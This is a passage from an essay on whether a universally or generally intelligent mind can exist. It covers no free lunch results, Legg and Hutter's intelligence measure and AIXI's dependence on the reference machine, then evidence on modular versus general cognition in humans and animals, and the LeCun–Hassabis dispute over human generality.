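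Part of the result holds without equal weights. For any learner that works only from data, there is a situation where it does badly and some other learner does well. If both remaining mushrooms are poisonous, the optimist gets both wrong and the pessimist gets both right, however unlikely that combination is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer to say that there is no universal learner, rather than that all learners are equally good. This weaker claim still rules out a mind that is best at every possible problem.

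### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence doesn't require success at everything. It is a weighted average over all computable environments, and *Universal Intelligence* gives the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the agent's score. The other terms are:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
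- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The goal is to collect reward, so a chess environment might give it for winning.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments where the total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, measured in bits. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition has to specify one, known as the reference machine.
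- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments of this kind.

In one example, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and earns a dollar if it is right. An agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time if the coins are fair. A more intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

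The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum has to be finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits these four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

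Legg and Hutter also used these weights to answer the objection that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They said the theorem doesn't apply because they hadn't weighted all environments equally. This is correct, but it makes the measure depend on a preference for simplicity that someone could reject. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments, but doesn't accept the appeal to Occam's razor.

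The measure does at least give narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would do, but suggested that they might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

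### How the reference machine changes the ranking

An example with two environments shows how the weights work. The first has a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 1/8, and the second has a complexity of 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.113, and B's is about 0.063.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 3 and 10 | Score with complexities 10 and 3 |
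|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

The last column swaps the complexities, as a different reference machine might. A program that is short on one computer can be long on another, just as an idea that takes one word in German may take a sentence in English. B's score is now about nine times A's, although neither agent has changed.

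Changing the reference machine can change complexity only by a limited amount. Any such machine can run programs written for another, given a translation program, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the translator. But in the example, a difference of 7 bits was enough to reverse the ranking, because it changes a weight by a factor of 128. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

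Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their main example is AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine. They describe an environment where AIXI's first action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. A different reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99.

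They can also make AIXI behave stupidly by building it with a bad reference machine. They choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and give a large weight to an environment that punishes every departure from that policy with hell. AIXI conforms as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so, and since it never disobeys, it never finds out whether the threat was real. Similarly, for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that makes its score on the measure as close to the maximum as anyone likes.

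Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, so their results don't show that sensible choices would lead to very different rankings. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One approach was to find the machines that other machines can imitate most easily, but the calculation had no solution. Another is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore has much the same problem as the weighted averages of test scores in the previous section.

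### Why no agent dominates another everywhere

Dominance lets us compare systems without choosing weights, but the definition in the previous section requires one agent to do better than the other in every environment. No agent can dominate another in this sense over all computable environments, because some of them give every agent the maximum reward whatever it does.

A fairer test would allow ties. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. But Leike and Hutter proved that if the set of environments includes all computable ones, every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing or always takes the action it considers worst.

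To prove this, suppose a clever agent does at least as well as a foolish one everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then act differently after some sequence of events. Take an environment that produces this sequence and then gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that does what the fool does next, and 0 forever to any other. The fool does better there, which contradicts the assumption. A computer can simulate this environment, because the program needs only a finite list of events and the fool's next action. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment" because it favors the fool over any rival.

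The 2015 proof covered agents whose actions are never random, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the result for all agents. Leaving out very complicated environments wouldn't help either, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states.

Legg and Hutter illustrate a buddy environment with a story. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note, and anyone who answers "No" loses it. By the 13th note an intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes", but this time the man shoots them for it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. It would be strange to conclude that the two players are equally intelligent. But to be "better in every possible environment", the intelligent player would have to win this game too,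 along with every other game designed to punish sensible choices.

### What computers can't calculate

The limits described so far come from the range of problems. An agent is also limited in what it can work out, even when it has a suitable method.

AIXI considers every computable environment that might have produced its observations, weights each by simplicity, evaluates every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this exactly, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, which no program can calculate in general. To find the shortest program, a computer would have to check the shorter ones, and some of those may run forever without the computer ever being able to tell that they won't stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes Legg and Hutter's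 measure as only asymptotically computable, so approximations can approach the right value but there is no final step at which a computer has the exact answer. Legg and Hutter add that AIXI's calculations would be infeasible even if complexity were computable.

Perfection is therefore out of reach, but a program can come arbitrarily close to it. Leike and Hutter assume that agents value rewards less the further in the future they are, so rewards after some number of steps hardly matter. A program with a table of AIXI's choices up to that point would score almost as well as AIXI. Such a table exists for any level of accuracy, but it is little help to an engineer because there is no general procedure for filling it in.

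Planning is hard even in a world with simple rules that the planner knows completely. In 1994, Tom Bylander studied a basic form of planning in which a list of true-or-false facts describes the world, and each action requires some facts and changes others. He proved that deciding whether any series of actions leads to the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such problem quickly, although nobody has proved it.

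The number of possible situations doubles with each extra fact, so a hundred facts allow about 10³⁰ of them. The shortest plan can also be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 64 discs takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, so even a superintelligence that knew the solution would need more than 580 years to carry it out at a billion moves a second.

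These are worst cases, and many planning problems that people care about are much easier. Satellite navigation, for example, finds good routes across a continent in seconds. If no method can solve every planning problem quickly, humans can't either, so a machine can fail at the hardest problems and still be a far better planner than any human.

### From every possible problem to the things people do

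The no free lunch theorem applies to human learning as much as to machine learning. Averaged over every possible problem, people are no better than mice or coin flips. But chess, engineering and law are a tiny and very unusual selection from all possible problems, and the theorem doesn't prevent one mind from being better than another at all of them. If it meant that machines couldn't surpass people at everything people do, it would also mean that people couldn't surpass mice at these three.

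By the theorem, a machine that beats people at these things must do worse than them elsewhere, but the average shortfall can be tiny. Suppose the problems people care about are among the one in a million that compress well, and a machine's accuracy on that millionth is 40 percentage points higher than people's. Its accuracy on everything else must then be lower than theirs by an average of only about 0.00004 percentage points. Nearly all of those other problems are noise, where getting more answers right is luck. Wolpert and Macready note that one method might beat another by a wide margin on some problems and never lose by a wide margin on any, as long as it loses slightly on many more.

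A few human activities resemble buddy environments, such as the humans-only competitions that the previous section left off its list. In most others, like proving theorems, running companies and persuading voters, a better performance counts as better no matter who gives it.

No system can therefore be superior at everything, but these results don't rule out one that surpasses humans at everything humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to object to definitions of AGI that cover anything computable, and the objection is fair. But Good's definition requires only that a machine surpass people at human intellectual activities, and Bostrom's requires even less. Whether one system with finite memory and computing power could meet either definition depends on how much human domains have in common and how many resources each takes to learn. Answering that requires studying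 actual minds and machines.

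## How specialised human and animal minds are

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how far people use the same mental abilities in different domains. Some think the mind consists largely of modules, mechanisms that each evolved to solve one kind of problem and are of little use for any other. *Reason and less* describes the strongest form of this view, massive modularity, which holds that the mind has thousands of modules for problems such as choosing a mate or a leader. Others think that people rely heavily on a few general abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, in every domain.

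Evolution gives some reason to expect modules. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, explain that natural selection may be able to add or alter one module without disturbing the others, and that a module solves its problem quickly and with little effort. General intelligence relies on slow learning and may need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. Behaviour that looks intelligent can also be a fixed routine. A digger wasp measures a hole for its larva, which looks like thinking, but if it is interrupted at any point, it has to restart the whole sequence. People are more flexible than wasps, so the case for human modules depends on experiments.

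### Reasoning about cheats

Many of these experiments use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and participants say which cards they must turn over to check it. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, 5 of the first 128 students got this right. Nearly half chose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

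The psychologist Leda Cosmides found that people do much better when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that 5–30% of people answer correctly when the rule only describes a fact, and 65–80% when they are looking for cheats. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain this, because people do badly with a rule about drinking orange juice with cereal but well with an invented bargain in which anyone who gets a face tattoo receives cassava root. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern.

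Framing a rule as an exchange doesn't simply make people more logical either. Cosmides tested rules worded so that anyone with a tattoo receives cassava. Logically, only a tattooed person who received no cassava would break such a rule, but people picked the cards that would expose a cheat, someone who took the cassava without getting the tattoo. She proposed that humans have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, because trading favours benefits people only if they can avoid partners who take and don't give.

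Critics accepted the results but suggested broader explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people have a general scheme for rules about permission, of the form "to do this, you must first do that". The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the answers depended on how people interpret the rule, as did Dan Sperber and colleagues. Cosmides and colleagues tested these ideas with rules that all gave permission but didn't all involve cheating. In one experiment, a tribal law required people to tie a red rock to their ankle before some activity. In another, only children who lived in a certain city could attend its excellent school, and participants checked the paperwork of volunteers who had assigned the places.

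| Rule and situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Red rock needed for going out at night | 80% of 25 people |
| Red rock needed for staying home | 52% of 25 |
| Red rock needed for taking out the garbage | 44% of 25 |
| School places, mothers may have cheated for their own child | 68% of 34 |
| School places, angry volunteers may have caused chaos on purpose | 45% of 33 |
| School places, absent-minded volunteers may have made mistakes | 27% of 33 |

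The school results are hard to explain by how people interpreted the rule, because the rule was the same in all three versions. People were much better at checking for violations when a violation would expose someone who had cheated on purpose and gained from it. The results for the red rock are less clear. Going out at night is a treat for students and staying home isn't, so the drop from 80% to 52% fits the theory. But 52% is still far better than people usually do with rules about facts, so a more general grasp of permission may explain part of their success.

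Performance on the garbage rule also rose to 72% when the story said that the rock protected people from danger. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a second mechanism, for reasoning about precautions. A theory that can add a module for each exception risks being able to explain any result, but they have some independent evidence for this second mechanism, since brain damage can impair reasoning about exchanges and leave reasoning about precautions intact.

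None of this shows that the mechanism evolved for the purpose. Children can detect cheats at three or four, the youngest age anyone has been able to test, but by then they have had several years of sharing toys. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that what a problem is about also affects how well language models reason. Language models did not evolve to detect cheats, although they may have picked up the pattern from human writing. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) reports that g seems to play a part in cheater detection and social exchange, which would be surprising if an isolated module were solely responsible for them. The experiments are good evidence that people reason in specialised ways, but weaker evidence about where those ways come from.

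### What infants start with

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has looked for specialised mechanisms in babies, who have had less time to learn. She argues that humans begin life with a handful of core knowledge systems, which represent objects, agents and their goals, numbers, the geometry of places, and perhaps social partners. Each system has its own limits, which helps researchers tell them apart.

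Numbers give a good example. Fei Xu and Spelke showed six-month-old babies pictures of 8 dots until they lost interest. The babies then looked longer when the number changed to 16, but not when it changed to 12, so they could tell numbers apart only if one was much larger. Lisa Feigenson and colleagues had slightly older babies watch an experimenter put crackers into two containers, then let them crawl to one. The babies tended to choose 3 crackers over 2, but chose at random between 2 and 4, even though 4 is twice 2 just as 16 is twice 8. The usual explanation is that the babies tracked each cracker as a separate object, and that the system for tracking objects fails above three.

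Nick Nolan, a reader of the debate on Aaronson's blog, took Spelke's work to show that people are built for picking berries, avoiding predators and living in small groups, and slow down when they try anything else. He is probably right that they slow down, but adults can learn to do things that an infant's systems can't, such as counting to tell that 4 crackers are more than 2. Spelke suggests that language lets children combine what the separate systems represent.

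### Apes, toddlers and birds

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The researchers chose this age because the children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other minds. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for some of the tasks.

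| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward after it changes location | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
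| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other. But the social averages depend heavily on one task. Copying a solution, which each participant tried only three times, makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's average would be about 69% and the chimpanzees' 49%, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. That is still a substantial gap, and there is none in the physical scores.

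Herrmann and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation. The children also did better at most of the tasks about causes, so humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so it would have missed any general advantage that humans develop later in childhood. An adult human would presumably do better than any chimpanzee at reaching a reward with a stick.

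Later work with the same tests makes the physical scores harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, were surprised to find that macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. These animals may really be that similar, or the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. If the tests are too coarse, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees aren't good evidence that their general ability is equal.

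Food-storing birds are a clearer example of specialisation. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and lives on them through the winter. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay that depend less on buried food. The nutcrackers were best at remembering where something had appeared on a screen, but had no similar advantage in remembering its colour. A better general memory would have helped with both. Burkart and colleagues write that natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for places without making it cleverer in other ways.

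### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Comparisons between species can also mislead when one side has practised. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, trained chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version of a later test, five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to move around the screen, before white squares covered them. The animal then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% of trials right, and none of nine university students came close.

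But Ayumu had practised over many sessions and the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who then did substantially better than Ayumu, and concluded that there was no evidence of superior memory in chimpanzees.

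The claim that humans dominate chimpanzees at this memory task may be slightly too strong. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online and attracted about 170 players. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of the chimpanzee Ayumu's score, though the online version was easier because the numerals always ran 1, 2, 3 and so on with no gaps. Matsuzawa has reported that chimpanzees can reach 80% with eight numerals, while the best online player at nine scored 18%. Nobody seems to have given people anything like a chimpanzee's training at eight or nine numerals, so the question is still open. Ayumu's performance once looked like proof of a specialised chimpanzee memory, but it is now mostly evidence that practice matters.

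### Whether training in one domain helps in another

Practice with numerals made people better at remembering numerals. If the mind had a general ability that exercise could strengthen, practice should also help with unrelated tasks. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* distinguishes near transfer, between closely related domains such as geometry and calculus, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as chess and mathematics. It traces the standard explanation of transfer to Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who proposed over a century ago that learning carries over only to the extent that two domains share elements. If they were right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

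Chess players and musicians are more intelligent than average, but intelligent people may be more likely to take up chess. Researchers can test whether chess itself raises intelligence by teaching it to some children and comparing them with others. *Your move* summarises Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's review of 24 such studies, with 2,788 children in the chess groups and 2,433 in the comparison groups. Chess seemed to raise cognitive and academic scores by about a third of a standard deviation (one standard deviation is 15 IQ points).

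Many of the comparison groups carried on as usual. Children who start an exciting new activity with an enthusiastic teacher may improve for reasons unrelated to chess. Better studies have an active control group, which does some other new activity. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results for chess, music and working-memory training, and found smaller effects in better-designed studies. In a later review, *Cognitive Training*, they found that music, video games and memory training had an effect close to zero when compared with active controls. Too few chess studies have active controls for a firm conclusion, but the few that exist suggest the same. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about brain training for athletes.

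Burkart and colleagues were more hopeful about memory training, citing reviews in which some methods raised general intelligence. Sala and Gobet make a more persuasive case in their reviews because they explain why the earlier results looked good. Schooling may be an exception to the pattern. In a 2018 analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year raises IQ scores by about one to five points. However, school teaches many of the skills the tests use, so this may partly be near transfer.

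The lack of far transfer shows that most skills, once learned, are specific to their domain, but the ability to learn them may still be general. Taking up chess won't make a girl better at algebra, but she can learn algebra too, probably using much of the same attention and memory. If those capacities are general and fairly fixed, people would be able to learn very different things without any one of them improving the others.

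### What g measures

The main evidence for a shared capacity is g, the factor behind correlated test scores. Suppose a large group takes four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Puzzles | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

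All the correlations are positive, which psychologists call the positive manifold. They use factor analysis to check whether one hidden quantity could produce the whole table. A test's loading is its correlation with that quantity. If nothing else connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

We can then work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. If we multiply vocabulary's correlation with puzzles by its correlation with arithmetic, then divide by the correlation between puzzles and arithmetic, the other loadings cancel and leave the square of vocabulary's loading. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The other loadings are 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digit memory, and together the four loadings reproduce all six correlations. Real tables never fit this neatly, so software looks for the loadings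 that come closest to reproducing the correlations.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of about 44%. Burkart and colleagues give around 40% as typical for g in humans. The rest of the variation comes from abilities that only some of the tests share and from whatever is specific to each test. g also predicts success at school and work better than specific abilities do on their own. It correlates with brain size, and its correlation with working memory is about 0.72.

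g is real in the sense that the correlations are real and useful, but it is less clear that any single thing in the brain corresponds to it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25. The correlation between them is the number they share divided by the number each uses, 25/50, or 0.5. Every test then correlates with every other, and one factor explains half the variation, but that factor only summarises the overlap between tests.

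In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation for the same pattern, in which mental abilities start out independent and help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. Correlations between test scores can't easily distinguish these explanations from one based on a single underlying cause.

g doesn't rule out modules either, because it only describes differences between people. Nearly everyone has two hands, so the number of hands correlates with nothing, yet hands are essential to a great many skills. A module that worked equally well in everyone would also be invisible to factor analysis. And modules that varied could still produce a g if they all depended on the same blood supply or the same nerve cells.

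A measure that doesn't depend on differences within a population would be more useful for comparing people with machines. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes one that separates how capable an agent is from how general it is. Suppose two agents each solve 50 tasks out of 100. The first solves the 50 easiest, whatever they are about. The second solves every chess task, including the hardest, but fails easy tasks of other kinds. By this measure, the first agent is more general.

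### General intelligence in animals

Tests on rodents and primates find something like g, which we wouldn't expect if general intelligence were a human invention. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, a wide range of tasks to see whether the ones that did well on some also did well on others. The results were consistent with a general factor. Fernandes and colleagues compared primate species and found that the differences between them were also concentrated on a general factor, which they write as G.

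Burkart and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that general intelligence probably exists in mammals other than humans. They added that a statistical factor might not reflect reasoning and flexible behaviour, and that researchers had tested this connection much better in rodents than in primates. They also distinguished primary modules, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from secondary modules, which are skills that an individual learns and practises until they become automatic. Reading is a human example of a secondary module. A fluent reader can't look at a word without reading it, as one would expect if reading were an evolved module, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for such a module to have evolved.

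Several of the published commentaries objected to inferring that minds have a general intelligence from a general statistical factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that it shows how animals think or how their minds evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. They are right that the correlations alone don't establish a general intelligence, as Thomson's example shows. Burkart and colleagues had asked for further tests for this reason, so the disagreement is partly about how much to conclude before those tests are done.

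Others questioned the terms of the debate. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, found that the article used "general intelligence" in several different senses. Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, denied that a mind must be either modular or general, and that modules must be inflexible. The second point also matters for AI forecasts, because critics who call human intelligence "just" a set of specialised parts often assume that such a set couldn't be flexible. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules*, a more favourable commentary, endorsed the distinction between primary and secondary modules.

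### Whether g could go beyond the human range

Although Pinker accepts g, he told Aaronson that it is irrelevant to AI. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He also pointed out that since the 1970s, simple programs that couldn't drive a car or cure cancer have been able to beat people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits.

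The writer Sarah Constantin replied that Pinker's own position gave some support to the other side. As Aaronson summarises her argument, g accounts for much of the variation on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. It may therefore measure something that still makes sense well beyond the highest level any human has reached, even if not to infinity.

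Pinker is right about the scores themselves. An IQ score is a position in a population, with 100 as the average. A score of 160 is four standard deviations above that, which about one person in 32,000 should reach. A score of 200 would be one person in roughly 76 billion, far more people than are alive, so "an IQ of 900" has no definite meaning for a machine. But Constantin's argument is about whatever causes the scores. If people differ in g partly because some brains process information more efficiently, then efficiency could increase past the human range even though the IQ scale stops being useful there. Under Thomson's account there might be no single cause to increase, and engineers would have to improve many separate abilities, which would be more work but not impossible. We can't tell from the human evidence whether a machine would need one kind of improvement or many.

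### Culture and tools

Humans do many things that no ancestor ever did, such as algebra and flying aircraft. Evolution can't have given us modules for these, so people must be able to enter new domains with abilities that evolved for other purposes. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) argues that early humans needed intelligence because they lived by sharing knowledge and cooperating, and that people can apply abilities that evolved for physical and social problems to abstract ones. Pinker was responding to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin but thought abstract intelligence would have been useless to early humans, and so concluded that it needed a designer. Cosmides and Tooby also think that a mind made of many modules can be flexible, if it has further adaptations for handling information that is true only for a while or only in some circumstances.

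Cumulative culture extends this reach. Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it, so nobody has to invent algebra from scratch. Herrmann and colleagues argue that children's social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thinking, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Their results fit this idea, since the toddlers were no better with quantities than chimpanzees, whereas many adults can do calculus. But the results don't separate the effects of culture from those of a maturing brain. Culture also isn't enough on its own, because the apes in the study had grown up in close contact with people and still rarely copied a solution that someone had just shown them.

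Burkart and colleagues favour a broader version of the cultural explanation, in which social learning drove the evolution of general intelligence in other species as well. Octopuses don't fit this explanation well, because they are good at solving unfamiliar problems even though they are mostly solitary and short-lived, and seldom have anyone to learn from. So social learning is probably not the only way flexible intelligence can evolve, even if it is how humans evolved theirs.

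Tools also extend people's senses and memory. A physicist can use an instrument to measure electric fields too weak for anyone to feel, and written notes make up for a working memory that holds only a few items. But tools don't make the unaided mind any broader, and learning to use them takes time. A surgeon may train for more than ten years without getting any better at law. Together, people have become expert in thousands of domains they didn't evolve for, but each person has time to master only a few.

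## Whether human intelligence counts as general: LeCun, Hassabis and Deutsch

In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether human intelligence counts as general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have the memory to explore many lines of play.

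Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, as the no free lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are general in this sense. He was also impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

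Goldfeder and colleagues set out LeCun's side of the argument at greater length in a February 2026 paper. They denied confusing the two ideas, because in their view humans have neither kind of intelligence. They wrote that even if brains could run any program in principle, limits on memory, time and attention mean that people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

### Tasks that people can't imagine

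LeCun says people have the illusion of being general because they judge themselves by the tasks they can imagine, and they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. This is a good reason not to trust the feeling of being general. But it doesn't show how much is beyond their comprehension, and many of the tasks people fail at are easy to describe.

LeCun's best example, which *Human ≠ AGI* quotes, is one of these. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut a baby's fibres and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would get the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the image would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

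Nobody has tried this, but he is probably right. A programmer with enough recordings could still work out which fibres carry neighbouring points of an image, because those points usually have similar brightness, and then build a device to restore the order. But nobody could do this by hand fast enough to see, since just writing down the signals from a single glance, at one per second, would take more than 11 days.

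Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a task is to look at 60 switches, each on or off, and answer yes or no. The switches can be set in about 10¹⁸ ways, and each task specifies the right answer for every setting, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ possible tasks. A brain that could store 10¹⁶ bits would have only 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ possible states, far too few to represent most of these tasks. But a data centre with a million times as much memory would have the same problem with 80 switches. The argument applies to every finite mind, so it can't show that humans are narrower than machines could be. In addition, most of the tasks it counts are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn.

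### Magnus Carlsen and the meaning of "good at chess"

Goldfeder and colleagues reject two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult has a broad range of abilities, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can specialise in any task they choose, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then presents humans as the model of it.

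They answer the first reason by pointing out that an ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. But the claim was only that adults can do many things, which doesn't require doing each of them brilliantly. A family doctor, for example, is a generalist even if she can't perform heart surgery.

Against the second, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They say he isn't any good compared with the best computers, and that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

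They are right about Carlsen, but it doesn't follow that humans lack generality. Generality depends on how many domains a mind can handle, not on how good it is at one of them, such as chess. If losing to a program made a mind less general, human minds would have become narrower in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, even though nothing about them had changed.

LeCun says people play chess badly because they lack speed and memory, which is different from being unable to learn the method. In 1952 the computer scientist Alan Turing played a game by working through his own chess program on paper, taking about half an hour per move. A person could in principle follow a modern program the same way. But if the program examined ten million positions a second, a person checking one a minute without sleeping would need 19 years to get through one second of its work.

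A domain that people couldn't learn at all would be better evidence against human generality. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people. But some blind people have learned to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, so even this is a difference in skill.

### Chollet's and Yampolskiy's standards

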